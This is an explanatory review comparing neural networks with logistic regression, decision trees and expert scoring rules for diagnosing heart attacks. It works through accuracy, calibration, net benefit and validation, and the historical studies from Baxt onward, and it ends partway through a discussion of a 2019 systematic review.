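# Neural networks versus statistical and rule-based methods in medical diagnosis: accuracy, robustness to noise and validation

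## What is being compared, and how is diagnostic accuracy measured?

Medical diagnosis means judging which disease a patient has from findings such as symptoms, an examination, blood tests and scans. Researchers began writing computer programs for diagnosis in the late 1950s. In the 1970s and 1980s the best-known programs were expert systems, which applied rules that specialists had written down. MYCIN, for example, held rules about bacterial infections. Statisticians meanwhile fitted equations to the records of past patients. From about 1990, researchers proposed neural networks for diagnosis in a growing number of studies. A neural network is a model made of layers of simple connected units. A computer adjusts the weights of the connections until the model's output matches known examples.

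Proposals to use neural networks for medical diagnosis often claimed that networks are more accurate than statistical models and rules, and that they cope better with noisy or incomplete measurements. Whether these claims hold can depend on which method the network is compared with, the kind of data and how errors are counted. Some of the best evidence comes from prognosis, the forecast of a later event such as a heart attack within ten years, which uses the same models and measures.

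### One patient, four methods

A 62-year-old man comes to an emergency department with central chest pain that began as he climbed stairs and has not eased with rest. He is sweating. He has a history of high blood pressure, though today's reading is normal, and no other risk factors for heart disease. His electrocardiogram (ECG, the recording of the heart's electrical activity) looks normal. A blood test finds 20 nanograms per litre of troponin T, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle; 99 of 100 healthy people have less than 14. His level of H-FABP, a second heart protein, is 5 nanograms per millilitre. Is he having a myocardial infarction, the death of heart muscle from lack of blood?

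An expert rule comes straight from doctors' judgement. A well-known example is the HEART score, which covers history, ECG, age, risk factors and troponin. A doctor gives each item 0, 1 or 2 points, and a total of 0 to 3 marks the patient as low-risk. Ashburn, O'Neill and colleagues (2021), in *Scoring systems for the triage and assessment of short-term cardiovascular risk*, report that the score's Dutch inventors wanted doctors to be able to remember it and add it up without a calculator, and that they did not formally derive it using statistics.

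The man's age and his one risk factor earn a point each, and his ECG earns none. History is harder to score because the original score relies on the doctor's impression. *Computerized Self-Reported Medical History Taking to Support Early Rule Out* instead counts three features: central pain, onset with exertion or emotion, and relief by rest or nitrates. He has two, which earns one point. *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Novel Point of Care High‐Sensitivity Troponin Assay* describes the original troponin scoring, in which a level between one and three times the upper limit earns one point. His total is 4, so the rule does not clear him.

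The score does fairly well for something so simple. When researchers applied it to 2,388 patients at ten Dutch hospitals, it marked 36.4% as low-risk, and 1.7% of those had a major cardiac event within six weeks. One flaw in its design is that troponin can add at most two points, so a patient with a clearly raised troponin can still end up in the low-risk group. Ashburn and colleagues add that two doctors often score the same patient differently. A full expert system applies the same idea on a larger scale. It has a knowledge base of many rules or disease descriptions, and a program called the inference engine that applies them to the facts of a case.

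Logistic regression starts from data. It gives each characteristic a weight, adds up the weighted values, and converts the sum into a probability p. The sum lives on the scale of log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p):

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Here the x's are the patient's characteristics and the b's are the weights, which a computer chooses so that the resulting probabilities best fit the recorded outcomes. For example, the Manchester Acute Coronary Syndromes (MACS) rule uses eight characteristics, and *Feasibility of the Manchester Acute Coronary Syndromes (MACS) decision rule* (Body, Boachie and colleagues, 2017) prints the whole formula. It starts at −4.83. Each nanogram of troponin T adds 0.068, so the man's 20 add 1.36. His H-FABP adds 0.59 and his sweating adds 1.85. An ischaemic ECG (one with signs of poor blood supply) would add 1.75, vomiting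 would add 1.72, and a systolic blood pressure under 100 would add 1.46. Worsening angina and pain in the right arm or shoulder have smaller weights. He has none of these five. The sum is −1.03, so the odds are 0.36 to 1 and the probability is 26%.

Without the sweating, the same man would have a risk of about 5%. The weight of 1.85 multiplies the odds by 6.4, whoever the patient is. (MACS predicts slightly more than infarction: its outcome is an infarction now or a major cardiac event within 30 days.)

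A decision tree is a sequence of yes/no splits that ends in a prediction. The computer searches every characteristic and every possible cut-off for the split that best separates diseased from healthy patients, then repeats the search inside each branch. For the man above, a hypothetical tree might split first on a troponin over 14, then on an ischaemic ECG, then on sweating, and end in a group of past patients of whom 30% had an infarction, so his estimated risk would be 30%. This procedure produced the North American Chest Pain Rule from data on 2,718 patients and 64 candidate variables. None of the 497 patients in the rule's low-risk branch had a major cardiac event within 30 days, but in a second set of patients only 4% qualified for early discharge under the rule.

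Single trees are crude, since everyone in a final group gets the same risk. Boosted trees get round this by adding up many small trees, each of which the computer fits to correct the errors of those before it. A random forest also combines many trees, but fits them independently on random resamples of the patients. Doudesis, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning for diagnosis of myocardial infarction using cardiac troponin concentrations*, used boosted trees for CoDE-ACS, a program that gives each patient with a possible infarction a score from 0 to 100. For a patient with characteristics x, the trees f₁ to f_K each contribute a number, and the sum is again a log-odds:

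ln(p / (1 − p)) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x)

The fitting minimises the prediction error plus a penalty for complicated trees. Doudesis and colleagues tried logistic regression, a random forest and a simple Bayesian method on the same 10,038 Scottish patients, and the boosted trees performed best. The study did not include a neural network.

A neural network with one hidden layer works in two steps. *Application of Neural Networks for classification of Patau, Edwards, Down, Turner* uses this design to detect chromosomal disorders from pregnancy screening data. First, each of m hidden units takes its own weighted sum of the patient's characteristics and passes it through a fixed function f, typically an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends:

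zⱼ = f(aⱼ + wⱼ₁x₁ + … + wⱼₙxₙ)

Then the output takes a weighted sum of the hidden units, which for a yes/no diagnosis becomes a probability exactly as in logistic regression:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = c + v₁z₁ + … + vₘzₘ

Training means finding the weights. The computer starts from small random values, calculates the output for patients whose diagnosis doctors already know, and measures the gap between output and diagnosis with an error function. It then uses back-propagation to work out which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error, moves every weight a little that way, and repeats this many times. Nobody specifies what a hidden unit should represent. If one ends up responding to "raised troponin in a patient with healthy kidneys", it does so because that response reduced the error.

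Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* that a neural network without a hidden layer is the same model as the regression. A network with a hidden layer differs from the regression only in what that layer makes possible.

### Curves and interactions

A plain logistic regression assumes that each characteristic has a linear effect on the log-odds, and that this effect does not depend on the other characteristics. In MACS, for example, one more nanogram of troponin adds 0.068 to the log-odds whether the patient goes from 10 to 11 or from 500 to 501. Both assumptions often fail in medicine. Blood pressure can be dangerous when it is very low or very high, so its effect is not linear. Troponin interacts with kidney function. Among the Scottish patients studied by Doudesis and colleagues, a troponin value above the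 usual limit was less likely to mean infarction in people with poor kidney function, because troponin can be high in them for other reasons.

To see how hidden units handle this, suppose the first unit (z₁) switches on when troponin is raised, and the second (z₂) only when troponin is raised and the patient has kidney disease. Let the output be −4 + 4z₁ − 2z₂.

| Troponin raised | Kidney disease | z₁ | z₂ | Log-odds | Risk |
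|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0 | −4 | 2% |
| no | yes | 0 | 0 | −4 | 2% |
| yes | no | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| yes | yes | 1 | 1 | −2 | 12% |

No plain regression on the two characteristics can produce this table. It can match the first two rows only if the weight of kidney disease is zero, and then the last two rows have to be equal. Units combine to form curves in the same way. Adding an S-shaped unit that falls as blood pressure rises out of the low range to another that rises at high pressures gives a U-shaped curve.

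But a statistician can build the same patterns into a regression by hand. Adding a third term, the product of raised troponin and kidney disease, with a weight of −2, makes the regression reproduce the table exactly. To fit curves, the statistician can transform a variable (for example, by taking the logarithm of troponin), use splines, which join short curved pieces smoothly, or use fractional polynomials, which try out a set of powers. According to *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), researchers using regression have to look for curves and interactions and specify them, whereas methods such as boosted trees and neural networks find them in the data but need more patients to do so reliably.

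Ma, Dhiman and colleagues (2023), in *Poor handling of continuous predictors in clinical prediction models using logistic regression*, reviewed 118 studies from July 2020, three quarters of them prognostic. In 100 of these, they found no sign that anyone had checked for curved relationships. More than half of the studies cut at least one continuous measurement into categories, most often two. MACS does this with blood pressure, so a reading of 99 multiplies the odds by 4.3 and a reading of 101 leaves them unchanged. A network that beats a regression of this kind may have done so only because the regression was poorly built, so a fair test needs a carefully built one.

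### Tables, images and waveforms

All the examples so far use tabular data, with one row per patient and a few columns that each record one characteristic. A raw ECG, by contrast, contains 60,000 numbers (twelve leads sampled 500 times a second for ten seconds), none of which means anything by itself. The diagnosis depends on the shape that neighbouring values form together. The same is true of the pixels of an X-ray. MACS relies on the doctor to look at the ECG trace and enter yes or no for ischaemia. CoDE-ACS also takes a finding from the ECG as input rather than the raw signal.

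A regression on 60,000 raw voltages would make little sense, because the same heartbeat a tenth of a second later would fall in different columns. Networks for images and waveforms have many layers and small filters that slide along the signal, so they can detect a shape wherever it occurs. Hu and colleagues consider machine learning clearly superior for images and text, but are uncertain whether it is superior for tables. A result from one kind of data is therefore weak evidence about the other, even when both papers test neural networks.

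### Overfitting and validation

More flexible models have more weights to estimate. A regression on eight characteristics has nine, while a network with the same eight inputs and five hidden units has 51. If there are few patients, the network can use the extra weights to fit chance features of the sample, for example that all three patients with a left-sided toothache had infarctions. Learning features that do not recur in new patients is called overfitting. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe two signs of it in new data. The model ranks patients less well than it seemed to, and its risk estimates are too extreme, meaning too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones.

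Logistic regression can also exaggerate the differences between patients when it is fitted to few cases. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) mainly tested networks pretrained on large numbers of artificial tables, using simulated patients whose true risk was known. Its reference method was a logistic regression with a built-in guard against overfitting. When this regression was fitted to 200 patients, about 20 of whom had the disease, the true differences in log-odds were typically only about 0.72 to 0.75 times as large as the predicted ones. Where the predicted odds for one patient were 7.4 times another's, the true ratio was nearer 4.3. With a disease rate of 3%, the log-odds factor fell to about 0.53 in the simplest scenario. Real studies are often this small. The median study in the review by Ma and colleagues had four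 diseased patients (or other events) for every candidate weight in its model.

Remedies include a penalty on large weights, fewer hidden units, or a simpler model. Van Calster and colleagues argued in 2019 that it is reasonable not to develop a model at all when the dataset is very small.

Because of overfitting, a model's performance on its training patients is weak evidence of its accuracy, so researchers use internal and external validation. Internal validation tests the model on patients from the same source as the training data. In the simplest form, researchers set some of these patients aside before training. Cross-validation splits the data into, say, ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set. Bootstrapping draws many random resamples of the data. External validation uses patients from another place, time or setting. Doudesis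 and colleagues used repeated ten-fold cross-validation in Scotland, then external validation on 10,286 patients from seven cohorts in other countries.

Internal validation can reveal overfitting, but not what happens when a hospital measures troponin with a different machine or admits a different mix of patients, because the machine and the patient mix are the same in the training and test data.

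### Counting errors in 1,000 patients

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people with chest pain, 100 have an infarction. This 10% rate is realistic. Fewer than one in ten patients with chest pain in US emergency departments has an acute coronary syndrome (infarction or a threatened one), according to Ashburn and colleagues, and 13% of the external patients studied by Doudesis and colleagues had an infarction. A test given to the hypothetical group flags 90 of the 100 people with infarctions and clears 720 of the 900 others.

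| | Infarction | No infarction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags the patient | 90 (true positives) | 180 (false positives) | 270 |
| Test clears the patient | 10 (false negatives) | 720 (true negatives) | 730 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the test classifies correctly, here 810 in 1,000, or 81%. A doctor who called everyone healthy without looking would be right for 900, or 90%, but would miss every infarction. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for cardiologists, warns that accuracy can be highly misleading when one outcome is much more common than the other, so a figure of "90% accurate" cannot be interpreted without knowing how common the disease was.

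Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients that the test flags, here 90%, and specificity is the share of healthy patients that it clears, here 80%. The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct, here only 90 of 270, or one in three. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared patients who are healthy, here 720 of 730, or 98.6%. Whether that is good enough is a medical question, and Ashburn and colleagues report that most emergency doctors will accept a miss rate below 1%. This test's ten misses exceed that limit whether they are counted against the 100 infarctions (10%) or against the 730 patients it would send home (1.4%).

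Predictive values change with the disease rate. If only 20 of the 1,000 had an infarction, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 18 true alarms and 196 false ones, so about one alarm in twelve would be right. The same effect appears in real patients assessed with CoDE-ACS. In the external cohorts, where 13% of patients had an infarction, 75.5% of those with a high score on arrival had one. In a US cohort where 4% had an infarction, the figure was 61.5%, although specificity was slightly higher.

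Predictive values also depend on how a method sorts patients. Doudesis and colleagues compared CoDE-ACS with the HEART pathway, a stricter version of the HEART score with a second troponin test after three hours, in 2,271 patients. Of the patients classed as high-risk, 69.7% had an infarction with CoDE-ACS and 19.0% with the pathway. This comparison is unfair to the pathway, which has only two groups. Its high-risk group was everyone it had not cleared, 84% of all patients, so the infarction rate in that group could hardly be far from the overall rate of 16%. Comparing the share of patients each method cleared is fairer, and the difference is still large. CoDE-ACS cleared 66% and the pathway 16%, with almost no missed infarctions in either case.

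Machine-learning papers often report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of positive predictive value and sensitivity, which is 0.49 in this example. F1 ignores the 720 patients whom the test correctly cleared, which is odd in medicine, where sparing healthy people a hospital stay is one of the main purposes of a test. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) assessed 32 measures in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. They found that only F1 failed both of their criteria, because it can favour a wrong model over the correct one and it mixes statistical performance with clinical value.

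None of these measures asks how bad each error is. Net benefit does. It takes the true positives and subtracts the false positives, after weighting them by the harm of acting on a false alarm relative to the good of catching a real case. The weight follows from the decision threshold t, the risk at which a doctor would just be willing to act:

net benefit = (true positives / all patients) − (false positives / all patients) × t / (1 − t)

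A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine false alarms for each real infarction found, so each false alarm counts one ninth as much as an infarction found. For the test above, net benefit is 0.09 − 0.18 × (0.1/0.9) = 0.07, equivalent to finding 70 infarctions per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. Treating everyone as ill gives 0.10 − 0.90 × (0.1/0.9) = 0, and treating no one as ill gives 0 by definition, so the test is worth using at this threshold.

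The better option can change with the risk at which doctors would act. If they would act at a risk of only 1%, a false alarm counts one ninety-ninth as much as a correctly detected case. The test then scores 0.088 and treating everyone as ill scores 0.091, so it is better to ignore the test. The threshold has to come from medical judgement, and it will vary. Van Calster and colleagues report in their 2024 paper that clinicians from different countries gave thresholds ranging from 5% to 40% for a model that guides surgery on ovarian tumours.

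### Ranking patients and getting the risk right

Most models give a risk rather than a yes or no, so their sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold. A lower threshold catches more infarctions but raises more false alarms. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. CoDE-ACS reached an AUC of 0.953 in its external patients.

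The AUC sees only the order. Take five patients, two of whom have an infarction, and two models:

| Patient | Infarction | Risk from model A | Risk from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 85% | 8.5% |
| 2 | no | 50% | 5% |
| 3 | yes | 40% | 4% |
| 4 | no | 20% | 2% |
| 5 | no | 5% | 0.5% |

There are six pairs of one ill and one healthy patient. Both models rank five of them correctly and wrongly rank patient 2 above patient 3, so both have an AUC of 5/6, or 0.83. But the risks from model A add up to 2.0 expected infarctions, matching the two that occurred, while those from model B add up to 0.2. With a threshold of 10%, model A flags four patients, including both who had infarctions, and model B flags nobody.

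Model B lacks calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual risk. Of the patients given a risk of 20%, about 20% should have the disease. Researchers usually check this by plotting observed against predicted risk, where a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. They often report two numbers with the plot. The first is the ratio of observed to expected cases, which was 1.23 for the ovarian model in new patients, meaning 23% more cancers than predicted. The second is the calibration slope, which is 1 when the spread of predicted risks is right and below 1 when they are too extreme, as with the factors of 0.72 and 0.53 in Ebrahim's simulation. A logistic regression for narrowed coronary arteries, developed at 18 European and American centres, had a slope of 0.63 in Innsbruck and overestimated risk overall. The Brier score combines ranking and calibration. It is the average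 squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, with 1 for ill and 0 for healthy, so lower is better. Giving everyone in the group of 1,000 a risk of 10% scores 0.09.

Models that doctors have used can rank patients about equally well but differ in calibration. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) cite a British comparison of two formulas for the ten-year risk of heart disease, which is prognosis rather than diagnosis. Their AUCs were 0.771 and 0.776. At the traditional 20% threshold, doctors would select 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment using the first formula and 206 using the second, because the second overestimated risk. The second formula was therefore the worse guide to treatment, despite its slightly higher AUC. Readers often can't notice such problems because abstracts leave out calibration. *Risk prediction for individual patients* found that, of 44 abstracts of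 studies that tested two well-known heart-risk scores, 96% gave the AUC and 22% gave any number for calibration.

The study by Yusufujiang and colleagues bears most directly on how networks compare with regression. They fitted several models to the same six characteristics of 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg, 19% of whom had one. An ordinary logistic regression and a network with one hidden layer both had an AUC of 0.84, though this may be too high for both models because it was measured on the patients used to train them. At the 2% threshold that doctors use for this disease, the regression had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 31%, while the network had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 75%.

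The paper describes both models as well calibrated, but in its figures about 5% of the patients to whom the network gave a risk under 2% had a clot, so the network's risks were too low in the range where the decision is made. Net benefit, calculated from the published sensitivities and specificities, is 0.173 for the regression, 0.150 for the network and 0.172 for treating every patient as if they had a clot. The regression is barely better than treating everyone, and the network is worse. Recalibration, which refits the level and spread of the risks on new patients, might well correct the network's risks, but it would not change how the network ranks patients, so the AUC would stay at 0.84.

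## How did the first diagnostic neural networks compare with doctors, rules and regression?

Much of the early work on diagnostic neural networks tried to identify which emergency department patients with chest pain were having a heart attack. Missing a heart attack can be fatal, so doctors admitted patients readily, and the vast majority of those admitted turned out not to have cardiac ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. Other researchers were already applying decision trees and regressions to this problem when the first networks appeared.

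### The rule to beat

The best-known of these aids was a decision tree that the American physician Lee Goldman and colleagues published in 1988. A doctor answers yes/no questions that place the patient in one of 14 groups, labelled A to N. In Medical Algorithms' *protocol for evaluating patients with chest pain in the emergency department*, the first question is whether at least two ECG leads show ST elevation or Q waves (changes in the trace that often accompany an infarction) that are not known to be old. If they do, the patient goes straight into group N. Later questions include whether pressing on the chest reproduces the pain and whether the pain is stabbing.

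According to Skyscape, a medical reference publisher, 75% of patients in group N had an infarction, compared with 11% to 26% in five other groups and 1% to 8% in the remaining eight. Goldman recommended a coronary care bed for patients in the six groups at 11% and above. Medical Algorithms gives the cut-off as a risk of 7%, which means accepting about 13 unnecessary coronary care beds for each infarction.

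In *Evaluation of Technologies for Identifying Acute Cardiac Ischemia in Emergency Departments*, a review for the US government, Lau, Ioannidis and Balk (2001) put the Goldman protocol's sensitivity at about 90%. They also describe a trial at a teaching hospital that found no difference in admissions, length of stay or estimated costs between a group using the protocol and a control group. According to *The Goldman algorithm revisited*, few hospitals routinely used such programs nearly a decade after Goldman validated the protocol.

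### Baxt's networks

The emergency physician William Baxt published the first of a series of networks for the same problem in *Use of an Artificial Neural Network for Data Analysis in Clinical Decision-Making* (Baxt, 1990). He had the records of 356 patients with chest pain, 120 of whom had an infarction, and trained the network on a random half of them. Among the rest, it correctly identified 92% of the patients with infarctions and 96% of those without.

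The test half held only about 60 infarctions, so the 92% sensitivity has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 82% to 96%. When Baxt removed the patients whose ECG already showed an infarction, leaving those for whom a doctor most needs help, sensitivity fell to 80%. Baxt judged the result substantially better than anything reported for physicians or other methods, but those results came from different patients. One in three of Baxt's patients had an infarction, far above the usual rate among emergency patients with chest pain.

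In 1991 Baxt compared a network directly with physicians in diagnosing myocardial infarction, using the same 331 patients. The network had a sensitivity of 97.2% and a specificity of 96.2%, against 77.7% and 84.7% for the physicians. These percentages fit a group with 36 infarctions, of which the network found 35 and the physicians 28. A difference of seven patients is weak evidence, but the network also raised fewer false alarms, about 11 against 45, so its higher sensitivity did not come simply from diagnosing infarction more often. Baxt did not test a regression on these patients, so the study could not show whether the advantage was specific to the network or would appear with any method that weighs the findings consistently.

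In *A Neural Network Trained to Identify the Presence of Myocardial Infarction*, Baxt (1994) examined how individual clinical findings changed the network's output and found one sign that the hidden layer contributed something. Some findings had two distinct typical effects, depending on the patient's other findings, and some of these associations differed from accepted clinical teaching. A plain regression cannot represent this kind of interaction. Only a regression on the same patients could have shown whether the interactions improved the diagnosis.

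Baxt's next study, with Skora in 1996, again compared a neural network with physicians, this time prospectively in 1,070 patients. Lau and colleagues accepted that the network had high sensitivity and specificity in that study, but noted that nobody had shown any effect on patient care.

British researchers had compared a network with a statistical method earlier. Harrison and Kennedy (1990), in *The Multilayer Perceptron as an Aid to the Early Diagnosis*, reported that their network could outperform the admitting clinicians, a panel of senior physicians and a protocol built with conventional statistics. They ran it on a portable computer and stressed its high specificity, which matters when a doctor must decide whether to give clot-dissolving drugs long before laboratory results arrive. Kennedy, Harrison and Marshall (1994), in *A Comparison of Logistic Regression and Artificial Neural Network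 Models*, then compared a 39-input network with logistic regression and emergency doctors, using data on 1,470 patients from Edinburgh and Sheffield.

### Did the network cope with missing data?

A good deal of the support for the claim that networks tolerate incomplete data comes from one study, *A neural computational aid to the diagnosis of acute myocardial infarction* (Baxt, Shofer and colleagues, 2002). It used data from 2,204 emergency patients on 40 variables, which now included blood markers of heart damage. To imitate real use, it included only the information available when a doctor first saw the patient. The network detected 121 of 128 infarctions (94.5%) with a specificity of 95.9%, although patient records were missing 5% of the variables on average and 35% in the worst cases.

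The result does not fully support Baxt and colleagues' conclusion that the network maintains its accuracy when data are missing. It is a single accuracy figure for patients who mostly had small gaps in their data. To measure tolerance, a researcher would delete values from complete records and see how much accuracy falls, or test a second method on data with the same gaps.

Missing values may also carry information. A doctor who suspects a pulled muscle may not order a heart marker, so a missing marker is some evidence that the patient has no infarction. A model can use this evidence until the hospital starts testing everyone.

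Neural networks also have no built-in way to handle missing data. A hidden unit's weighted sum needs a number for every input, so researchers must either fill in the missing values or drop the record. In *A comparison between neural networks and other statistical techniques*, Plate, Bert and colleagues modelled cancer risk from smoking and drinking habits. They dropped 5,901 of their 15,463 records because of missing data, writing that neural networks had no simple methods for handling it. A researcher who fills in missing values for a network can use the same values in a regression.

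*A neural network aid for the early diagnosis of cardiac ischemia* (2002) reports the most relevant test of Baxt's approach, using the same registry of 2,204 patients. Researchers trained a network to detect ischaemia, a broader target than infarction, and compared it with two existing diagnostic aids and a regression. The network had a sensitivity of 88.1% and a specificity of 86.2% and was more accurate than all three. This is evidence for the network because the comparison included a regression this time. But 41% of the heart-marker values were missing, so the result could depend heavily on how the researchers filled those gaps for the regression. They also tested only within the registry, leaving out some patients at a time and training on the others.

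The win over the two existing aids means less, because an aid from elsewhere is at a disadvantage against any model built on local patients. Tsien, Fraser and colleagues (1998) show how large that disadvantage can be in *Using Classification Tree and Logistic Regression Methods to Diagnose Myocardial Infarction*, a study that included no neural networks. They built a decision tree and a regression from 630 Edinburgh patients. They then compared these with an older regression built from Edinburgh data and a tree that Goldman's group had published in 1982, testing all four on 622 other Edinburgh patients and 500 from Sheffield. The table gives the AUCs.

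| Model | Edinburgh | Sheffield |
|---|---|---|
| New decision tree | 0.940 | 0.896 |
| New logistic regression | 0.943 | 0.893 |
| Older Edinburgh regression | 0.943 | 0.913 |
| Goldman's 1982 tree | 0.840 | 0.839 |

The new decision tree beat Goldman's decision tree by ten points in Edinburgh, where the new one was developed, but by only six in Sheffield, where neither was developed. If the new model had been a neural network, the Edinburgh result would have looked like a large advantage for networks over trees.

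### The network that went to a second centre

*An Artificial Neural-Network System for Diagnosis of Acute Myocardial-Infarction (AMI)* (Kennedy, 1997) tested a network on patients from a different centre, which Baxt's studies had not done. The network received 39 clinical and ECG findings, coded as 53 yes/no inputs. It was compared with linear discriminant analysis, an older statistical method that also adds up weighted characteristics, on the first 200 test patients, and with the admitting doctors on 91 patients from the other centre.

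| Patients and method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test set: network | 91.2% | 90.2% | 91.8% |
| First test set: discriminant analysis | 77.9% | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| Different centre: network | 52.4% | 80.0% | 73.6% |
| Different centre: admitting doctors | 28.5% | 76.9% | 65.1% |

(One of the network's figures in the first row must be slightly off, since accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity and cannot exceed both.)

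The percentages for the different centre are consistent with 21 infarctions among the 91 patients, of which the network detected 11. The doctors detected 6, but their figures fit a total of 86 patients, so five probably had no usable diagnosis from a doctor. The network clearly did better than the doctors, but a program that classified all 91 patients as healthy would have been right for 70 of them (77%), a higher accuracy than the network's.

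Small numbers alone can't explain the drop. The 95% confidence interval for 11 out of 21 is about 32% to 72%, still far below 91%. The change in patient mix doesn't explain it either. About 34% of the first test set had an infarction, against 23% at the different centre, but with its original sensitivity and specificity the network would still have been about 90% accurate there. A badly placed threshold would have lowered either sensitivity or specificity while raising the other, but both fell. Ordinary overfitting should have shown up in the first 200 patients, who were also new to the network, unless Kennedy had used them to choose between several versions of it.

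The remaining possible explanations are differences between the two groups of patients and in how staff recorded their data. The second group was probably harder to diagnose. Its doctors found fewer than three in ten infarctions, whereas the physicians in Baxt's 1991 study found nearly eight in ten. Baxt's network also lost 12 percentage points of sensitivity when he excluded the patients with an obvious ECG.

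The same finding can also mean different things in different hospitals. Kennedy and Harrison (2006), in *Identification of patients with evolving coronary syndromes by using statistical models*, studied this with a 25-input regression model and 3,462 patients from four British teaching hospitals. For each finding they calculated a likelihood ratio, which is how much more common the finding is in patients with the disease than in those without it. The ratios differed between hospitals, and Kennedy and Harrison attribute the model's poorer performance at other hospitals to those differences. For example, if nurses in one hospital write "sweating" for anyone slightly damp, the word is weaker evidence of disease there than it was in the training data.

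However, that regression lost far less accuracy than the 1997 network. It correctly classified 96.2% of the less obvious infarctions (those without ST elevation) in its training data and 91.9% at the three other hospitals. An earlier regression lost even less accuracy between hospitals. In *Early Diagnosis Of Acute Myocardial Infarction Using Clinical And Electrocardiographic Data*, Kennedy, Burton and colleagues (1996) derived models from 600 Edinburgh patients. The model with just six factors did best on new patients, with an accuracy of 84.3% on 510 more patients from Edinburgh and 83.6% on 662 from Sheffield. Adding more factors improved the fit to the training data but not the results on new patients.

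The 91 patients were too few, and perhaps too unusual, to show that simple regressions keep their accuracy at a new centre and networks don't. The published summary gives no figure for discriminant analysis at the second centre, so it is unclear whether the network was still more accurate there. Kennedy's study does show that 92% accuracy on new patients from one source can be a poor guide to accuracy on patients from another.

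In the 1996 study, a model that used only the ECG findings did nearly as well as those that added the patient's history and examination. Tsien and colleagues' tree also began with the same two ECG signs as Goldman's protocol. The importance of the ECG may explain why the regressions were so hard to beat. If a doctor's reading of it already provides most of the information, there are few nonlinear effects and interactions for hidden units to capture.

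### The critics, 1995 to 2002

Doubts about medical networks reached a wide readership in 1995, when *The Lancet* published Baxt's review of their clinical uses and Jeremy Wyatt's commentary "Nervous about artificial neural networks?". Jefferson and colleagues complained in a letter to the journal that researchers had not compared many of the "successful" networks with standard techniques. Plate and colleagues agreed and ran their own comparison.

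One study used neural networks to predict which of 28 cancers a patient had from age, smoking and drinking. This is closer to studying causes than to diagnosing someone in a clinic, but the methods are the same. The study trained the networks on 6,367 patients and tested them on 3,195. Networks with no guard against overfitting did worse than predicting the average rate for everyone. Even with the number of hidden units chosen by cross-validation, then a common remedy, they did worse than a regression on just age and years of smoking, which cut the prediction error by 7.1%. The best networks, which had a well-designed penalty on large weights, cut it by 8.3% and beat a fuller regression on 21 of the 28 cancers.

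The networks consistently performed slightly better. Plate and colleagues then simulated outcomes for the same patients that included thresholds and an interaction. On these data, the networks did about as well as a regression given the true pattern and considerably better than a plain regression. The networks could therefore find complex relationships, but the real data apparently had few of them.

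Schwarzer, Vach and Schumacher were harsher in *Artificial neural networks in oncology*. In their simulations, uncritical use of networks produced highly implausible risk curves, and they argued that the flexibility others praised could equally be a major concern. They also searched the cancer literature for common mistakes, such as poor estimates of how often a network would misclassify new patients. They concluded that there was no evidence so far that networks had brought real progress in either diagnosis or prognosis.

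Dybowski reported in *Neural Computation in Medicine* that more than 400 papers on neural networks in medicine appeared in 1998 alone. Yet a literature search published in 2001 found only 28 comparisons of networks with regression that included more than 200 patients, and some of these concerned prognosis. Networks did better in 10, regression did better in 4, and the two were about even in 14.

Of the eight studies with more than 5,000 patients, seven were ties and regression won the other, so all ten of the network's wins came from the 20 smaller studies. A flexible model should gain most from having more patients, so any general advantage for networks ought to have been clearest in the large studies. Wins only in smaller studies are what one would expect if chance produced some of them and researchers were slower to publish losses, and there were some signs of publication bias. The large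 studies may also have recorded fewer details about each patient, which would have given a network less information to use.

Counting how often each method won does not show by how much. For example, a table in *How artificial intelligence tools can be used to assess individual patient risk* lists a 1995 comparison on 3,453 patients with suspected ischaemia simply as "ANN superior" to logistic regression, with no margin. In 2002, Dreiseitl and Ohno-Machado examined the quality of the studies in *Logistic regression and artificial neural network classification models*, checking a sample of medical papers against criteria for building and testing both kinds of model.

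Meanwhile, emergency departments had begun using a regression model that calculates the probability of cardiac ischaemia from a patient's symptoms and ECG. Manufacturers built it into ECG machines that print the result at the top of the trace. In their 2001 review, Lau and colleagues report that in large controlled trials, doctors who had this probability admitted fewer patients without ischaemia and no fewer of those with it. They found no such evidence for Baxt's network.

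## Do neural networks beat logistic regression and decision trees on patient records?

A count of wins and ties, like the one published in 2001, gives careless comparisons the same weight as careful ones. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) measured the size of each difference and checked whether each comparison was fair. It defines machine learning as neural networks, trees and other methods that detect curved relationships and interactions more or less automatically. Once the reviewers set aside the doubtful comparisons, these methods had, on average, no advantage over logistic regression.

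### The 2019 review

The reviewers searched for papers from January 2016 to August 2017 that predicted a yes/no outcome with both logistic regression and machine learning. Of 927 papers, 71 qualified. Fifty of these were prognostic, 19 were diagnostic and two were both. The reviewers excluded models that classify single images or signals, and papers that introduced a new modelling method, whose inventors have an interest in showing that it performs well.

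The studies were typically small, with medians of 1,250 patients, 19 candidate characteristics and eight cases per characteristic. Thirty papers used single decision trees, 28 used random forests and 26 used neural networks. Of the network papers, 22 used one hidden layer and only three clearly used more, so the review provides little evidence about large modern networks.

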